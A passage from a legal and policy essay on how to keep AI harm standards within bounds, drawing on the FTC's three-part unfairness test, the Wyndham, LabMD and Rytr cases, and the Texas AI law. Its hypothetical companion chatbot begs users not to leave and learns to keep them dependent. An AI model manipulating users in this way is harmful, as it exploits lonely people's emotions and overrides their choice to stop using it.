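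Schuett and colleagues' approach needs regulators who are skilled, well staffed and fair. They partly recognize this when they call for governments to build up capacity urgently. The American disputes of 2026 give some reason to doubt that every government will supply such regulators. An official who is angry with one company can more easily use a phrase like "unacceptable risk" against it than a published test. But a rule can single out a company too, even if everyone applies it consistently, because legislators could choose a threshold that only one developer exceeds.

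Neither argument seems to settle the matter for all of AI law. Rules are probably better for conduct that is common and easy to observe, such as labelling AI-generated images, checking users' ages or reminding them to take a break. The work of drafting such a rule is spread across thousands of companies, and a mistake in it is rarely disastrous. Standards make more sense for dangers that are rare, severe and unfamiliar, where a few developers have most of the relevant knowledge. The case for standards is weaker without Hart's safeguard of explaining the standard before penalizing anyone.

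Schuett and colleagues expect regulation to become more rule-based as knowledge improves. This is a reasonable plan, but it depends on somebody writing the later rules. An agency used to discretion may not want to give it up, and the supposedly temporary Soviet analogy clause lasted 36 years. AI companies are at least better placed than Soviet defendants to demand clearer rules, though the largest will also have the most influence over those rules.

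## What can keep a harm standard within bounds?

A legislature that wants the flexibility of a harm standard can still limit how officials use it. The United States has probably been trying to do this the longest. Since 1938 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has had the power to stop "unfair" business practices, a word Congress at first left undefined. The FTC overreached in the 1970s, and Congress later enacted a three-part test for unfairness. The test has made it much easier to argue about whether a practice is unfair, but an AI case from 2024 suggests the result can still change with the agency's leadership.

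### From "unfair" to a three-part test

Congress deliberately chose a broad term when it created the FTC in 1914 to police "unfair" competition. A Senate committee had considered listing the forbidden practices, but decided that if it wrote twenty of them into the law, businesses could invent others. Kursky made much the same argument for the Soviet analogy clause in 1922.

In 1964 the FTC named three factors it would consider: whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it substantially injured consumers. Beales, who directed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, recounted in 2003 that the agency came to treat any one of these as enough. In the late 1970s it tried to ban all advertising aimed at children, partly because it considered such advertising immoral. Its chairman, Michael Pertschuk, thought the agency could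 use the same power against tax cheats, polluters and employers of illegal immigrants. The *Washington Post* called the agency the "National Nanny", and Congress cut off its funding and shut it down for several days.

Some of that advertising may well have harmed children. The problem was that a company can study the harm its advertisements do, but not what a majority of five commissioners will find immoral.

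In December 1980 the FTC (1980) sent two senators a statement, signed by every commissioner, that dropped the test of immorality and made injury to consumers the main question. An injury now had to meet three conditions:

1. It is substantial. This usually means lost money or a risk to health or safety. "Trivial or merely speculative" harm does not count, and emotional harm ordinarily does not either, but a small harm to many people can.
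2. Benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC also counts what a remedy would cost, including weaker incentives to innovate.
3. Consumers could not reasonably have avoided it. One company's servicemen, for example, took customers' furnaces apart and refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy parts or services.

Congress wrote these conditions into the statute in 1994 and added that public policy could not be the primary basis for a finding of unfairness.

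Beales describes two cases from the 1980s that show how the test works. The pest control company Orkin had promised customers a fixed annual fee for life, then raised it on 207,000 contracts. Each customer lost only about seven dollars a year, but Orkin gained over $7.5 million. International Harvester had not warned farmers that fuel could erupt from its tractors. The accident rate was below 0.001%, but the injuries were serious, a warning would have cost almost nothing, and farmers had no other way to learn of the danger. The FTC found both practices unfair, for reasons a reader can understand without knowing the commissioners' moral views.

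North Carolina's courts, by comparison, kept using words like "unethical" in the state's law on unfair practices. Sawchak (2012) argues that outcomes there are unpredictable because judges usually cannot explain why a practice does or does not fit these adjectives. To fix this, he proposes borrowing the FTC's condition that the injury was not reasonably avoidable.

For the companion chatbot, the test improves on a bare ban on "significant harm". The relief that lonely users feel clearly counts in the company's favour. Suicidal behaviour counts against it, but sadness after an update probably does not. The hardest question would be whether an adult could reasonably have closed the app. Beales argues that the FTC should leave fast food and fast cars to Congress because consumers choose them knowingly, and the company could say the same of its chatbot. The FTC would have a better case if the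 chatbot begged users not to leave. The test still does not specify how much comfort for thousands of people outweighs a grave injury to a few.

### Wyndham and fair notice

Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computer network three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took the payment card details of over 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The FTC sued in 2012, arguing that Wyndham's poor security was unfair. Wyndham replied that no rule had specified which security measures it needed.

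In August 2015 the federal appeals court in Philadelphia rejected that defence. Because the statute was civil and regulated business, the court required only a fairly low level of notice. Wyndham needed only to be able to reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair, and the three-part test required weighing the likely harm to customers against the cost of better security. The court accepted that some cases would be borderline, but this was hardly one of them. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had no firewall at critical points in its network and let some systems keep their factory passwords. After the second attack, at the latest, the company should have known that it had a problem.

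The court also pointed to a 2007 FTC guide that advised against many of these practices, and to the FTC's earlier complaints against other companies. But the judges admitted that it might be unfair to expect a business in 2008 to have read those complaints. They also found the resulting settlements of little use, because they set out what a company had to do in future without identifying what had been illegal.

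Wyndham's strategy seems to have hurt it. American courts sometimes require an agency to make its interpretation of the law known with "ascertainable certainty" before anyone can be liable under it. Wyndham wanted this stricter standard, but it also insisted that the FTC had never issued an interpretation that deserved deference. The court concluded that it was therefore interpreting the statute itself, and that a lower standard of notice applied. The ruling is good evidence that a harm standard can give fair notice to a careless company, but much weaker evidence that it can do so for a careful company that guesses wrong.

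### LabMD and the order to be "reasonable"

LabMD was a small laboratory that tested for cancer. Around 2005 somebody installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on its billing manager's computer, against company policy, and exposed a file with the personal details of 9,300 people. In 2008 the security firm Tiversa downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that the file was spreading online. LabMD refused, and Tiversa arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

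The FTC brought a case against the laboratory LabMD in August 2013. The agency's administrative judge dismissed it, finding no proof that substantial injury had occurred or was likely. The commissioners, who had approved the complaint, heard the appeal and reversed the judge's decision. They ordered LabMD, which had by then stopped operating, to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

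In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), the Eleventh Circuit cancelled the FTC's order. The court assumed that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but held that a command to be reasonable was unenforceable. It imagined the FTC returning to court because LabMD had not adopted some measure, "x". Experts for each side would disagree about whether a reasonable programme needed "x", and the judge would have no basis in the order for choosing between them. If the judge required "x" anyway, the FTC could come back for "y" and then "z", until the court was managing the business. LabMD, which was no longer operating, could have faced penalties of up to $41,484 for each violation or each day of a continuing one, so a month's disagreement might have cost it over $1.2 million.

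Solove and Hartzog (2018) called the ruling narrow and "far from crippling" for the FTC, while the law review comment *Policing Cyberspace* argued that it added confusion and seriously constrained the agency. The narrow reading looks better because the court objected to the wording of the remedy and suggested that the FTC could have enforced a simple order to stop employees from installing unauthorized programs.

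An agency can therefore use a vague standard to decide that a company did wrong, but should specify what the company must do next. The same rule would be useful for AI regulators. Article 82 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, lets an authority demand "all appropriate measures" against a risk. An order that only repeated those words to the chatbot company would have the same defect as the order against LabMD.

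### Rytr, before and after

Rytr sold an AI writing assistant with a feature for generating reviews and testimonials. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of deception and unfairness. The complaint, summarized in Hogan Lovells' *In rare move FTC sets aside Rytr order for burdening AI innovation*, alleged that some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews and that the feature had "no or de minimis legitimate use". Rytr settled, and in December the commissioners approved an order that banned the company from offering any service for generating reviews. The two Republican members dissented.

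President Trump took office the next month and dismissed the two remaining Democratic commissioners in March 2025. The FTC normally has five members, no more than three from the president's party, but by December only two were left. Both were Republicans (Broadband Breakfast, 2025), and one, Andrew Ferguson, had dissented in 2024 and was now chairman. On 22 December they cancelled the order, the first time the agency had done so under the White House's AI Action Plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Under the plan, the FTC was to review old orders and seek to lift any that "unduly burden AI innovation".

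The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* applies the same three-part test to the 2024 complaint and reaches the opposite result, although no new facts had emerged. It finds no substantial injury, because the complaint never alleged that anyone had published a false review. It also finds that the feature had benefits, such as providing a quick first draft. The 2025 order cites the tool's ability to produce "genuine-sounding, detailed reviews quickly" as evidence of a benefit, quoting words that the complaint had presumably meant as a warning.

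Both positions had weak points. Ferguson compared Rytr to a maker of pencils or printers, which somebody might also use for fraud, but Rytr offered a tool specifically for writing testimonials. It is also hard to think of an honest reason for one subscriber to generate thousands of reviews. But the FTC had promised in 1980 not to pursue speculative harm, and its case was open to the objection that it did so here, because it could not point to a single fake review.

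The test still has meaning. Ferguson had made the same argument in his dissent, before he had the votes, so he did not invent it to suit the new policy. The test also made it clear that the two sides disagreed about how likely the injury was and what the tool was good for. A dispute over whether Rytr was "unscrupulous" would have been much harder to follow.

But the test did not settle the disagreement, and the FTC's answer changed when its membership changed. The test probably works better on harm that has already happened, as in the Orkin case, than on predictions about how people will use a new product, and many AI cases will depend on such predictions. Rytr consented to both decisions in its case, so no court reviewed either one or ruled on which reading was correct.

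The reversal also makes the FTC's complaints a less reliable source of notice. The Wyndham court thought companies could learn from complaints against others. Any competitor that removed its own review feature after reading the Rytr complaint gave up business because of a theory the FTC abandoned about a year later. Parker Poe's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* (2025) interprets the new position as ruling out cases that rest mainly on speculative misuse by customers, but a future FTC majority could reverse that position.

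Such swings may become more common. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the president may dismiss FTC commissioners without cause. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports that one of the dismissed Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter, had been told only that her service was inconsistent with the administration's priorities.

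### Devices that tell companies where they stand

Legislators can also limit a harm standard in other ways, most of which can be combined with a definition like the FTC's. Each mainly helps the standard meet one or two of the tests of notice, consistency and review, and some do little without an independent court.

| Device | Test it mainly serves | Dependence on independent courts |
|---|---|---|
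| Published guidance | Notice | Low, but a court can give it weight |
| Safe harbour | Notice | High, because a court has to honour the defence |
| Warning before penalty | Notice | Moderate, if the agency skips the warning |
| Requirement of intent | Notice | High, because a court has to judge the evidence |
| Reasoned decisions | Review and consistency | High |
| Independent appeal | Review | Complete |
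| Expiry date | Review | Low |
| Approval by a higher body | Consistency | Low, but the body itself has to be independent |

An agency can publish guidance quickly and at little expense, and the FTC's 1980 statement shows how much good guidance can do. But the agency can usually withdraw it just as easily. In 2015 the FTC published a similar statement on unfair competition, the *Statement of Enforcement Principles Regarding "Unfair Methods of Competition"*, in which it acknowledged that it had sought no public comment on either that statement or the 1980 one. The FTC withdrew the 2015 statement in 2021, after a change of administration. The 1980 test lasted because Congress enacted it, whereas no legislature has enacted the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act.

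A safe harbour gives firmer protection, because a company that follows a named standard has a defence in law. The Texas AI law, *H.B. No. 149*, in force since January 2026, has an unusually generous one. A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with a risk framework from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology or with another recognized framework. But these frameworks mostly describe how to manage risk, not which products are acceptable, so "substantially complies" may be as hard to judge as "reasonable". The defence can also protect too much, since on a literal reading the company does not have to fix the violation it found.

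The same law requires the attorney general to tell a company in writing which provisions it has broken, then wait 60 days before suing. If the company corrects the violation, documents the correction and changes its policies, the state cannot sue. Otherwise, the company faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that it could have corrected, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that it could not.

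The FTC Act has a similar effect, since the agency generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair act. It can fine a company only for breaking an earlier order or a specific rule, or for knowingly doing what the FTC has already ruled unfair in another case. This is close to the first of Hart's two techniques, in which officials explain a vague standard before they punish anyone under it. But the warning does not help the first victims. Giving a company sixty days to correct a billing practice is sensible, but a correction period can't undo a harm such as a suicide. Warnings also give companies a reason to wait until somebody complains before they change what they do.

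A requirement of intent protects companies that cause harm by accident, and a company that sets out to cause a harm such as suicide cannot complain that the law gave it poor notice. DLA Piper's *Texas adopts the Responsible AI Governance Act* (2025) lists the higher standard of intent as one of the main differences between the Texas law and others. Under the Texas law, a company may not develop or deploy AI in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime. Unequal effects on a protected group are not enough by themselves to prove intentional discrimination.

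Because the Texas law depends on intent, it misses most of what worries people about AI. The makers of the companion chatbot never planned for anyone to become dependent on it, so the ban would not apply to them, even if the chatbot had learned by itself to keep users from leaving. Another provision applies only if a developer's "sole intent" is to violate constitutional rights, so a developer that also wanted to make money could argue that it is not covered.

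These protections limit penalties more than investigations. After a single complaint through the state's website, the attorney general can demand descriptions of a system's training data, outputs and safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* describes this authority as broad. Answering could be a real burden for a small company, even one that has done nothing wrong.

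### Devices that check the official

When an agency has to give reasons for its decisions, outsiders can see where it has been inconsistent. The Rytr reversal is a fairly good example, because anyone can compare its six pages with the complaint and the dissents. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic gave outsiders much less to examine. But as the two Rytr decisions show, a capable lawyer can write respectable reasons for almost any decision under an open-ended standard, so having to give reasons restrains officials mainly when someone else has the power to reject those reasons.

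Independent appeal provides that power, but it can be slow. LabMD won its appeal, and the court had suspended the order while it considered the case, but the ruling came almost five years after the complaint, too late to save the business. Many companies would rather settle than fight for years, and a settlement normally leaves the agency's theory untested. The FTC's in-house judge was quicker and also ruled for LabMD, but the commissioners could overrule him. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that the Supreme Court's ruling may also affect administrative judges' protection from removal, so his successors' independence is uncertain.

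An expiry date can limit a power or an order without a court reviewing the merits, because the power or order ends unless somebody renews it. The LabMD order would have expired in July 2036, twenty years after the FTC issued it, or later if the agency went to court over a violation. Twenty years is far too long for rules about software. A limit of two or three years would suit AI better. However, officials may renew a power out of habit, and companies might delay expensive safety work if they expected a duty to lapse. Even so, an expiry date would have made defenders of the Soviet analogy clause argue for keeping it.

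The last device is to require a higher body's approval before officials apply a standard in a new way. China required this for convictions by analogy, but its courts often found ways around it. Texas has a version that is harder to avoid. A state agency can suspend a company's licence or fine it up to $100,000 for violating the AI law, but only after a court has found a violation and the attorney general has recommended further action.

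Review by a higher body is a weaker check if the same person can dismiss everyone involved. The Congressional Research Service says Congress could still require agencies like the FTC to have a minimum number of members for any decision, or to decide by supermajority. A four-vote requirement would have blocked the 2024 order against Rytr, which passed three to two, and a three-member minimum would have stopped two commissioners from cancelling it. But these rules would also block good decisions, and a president could weaken the regulator by leaving its seats empty.
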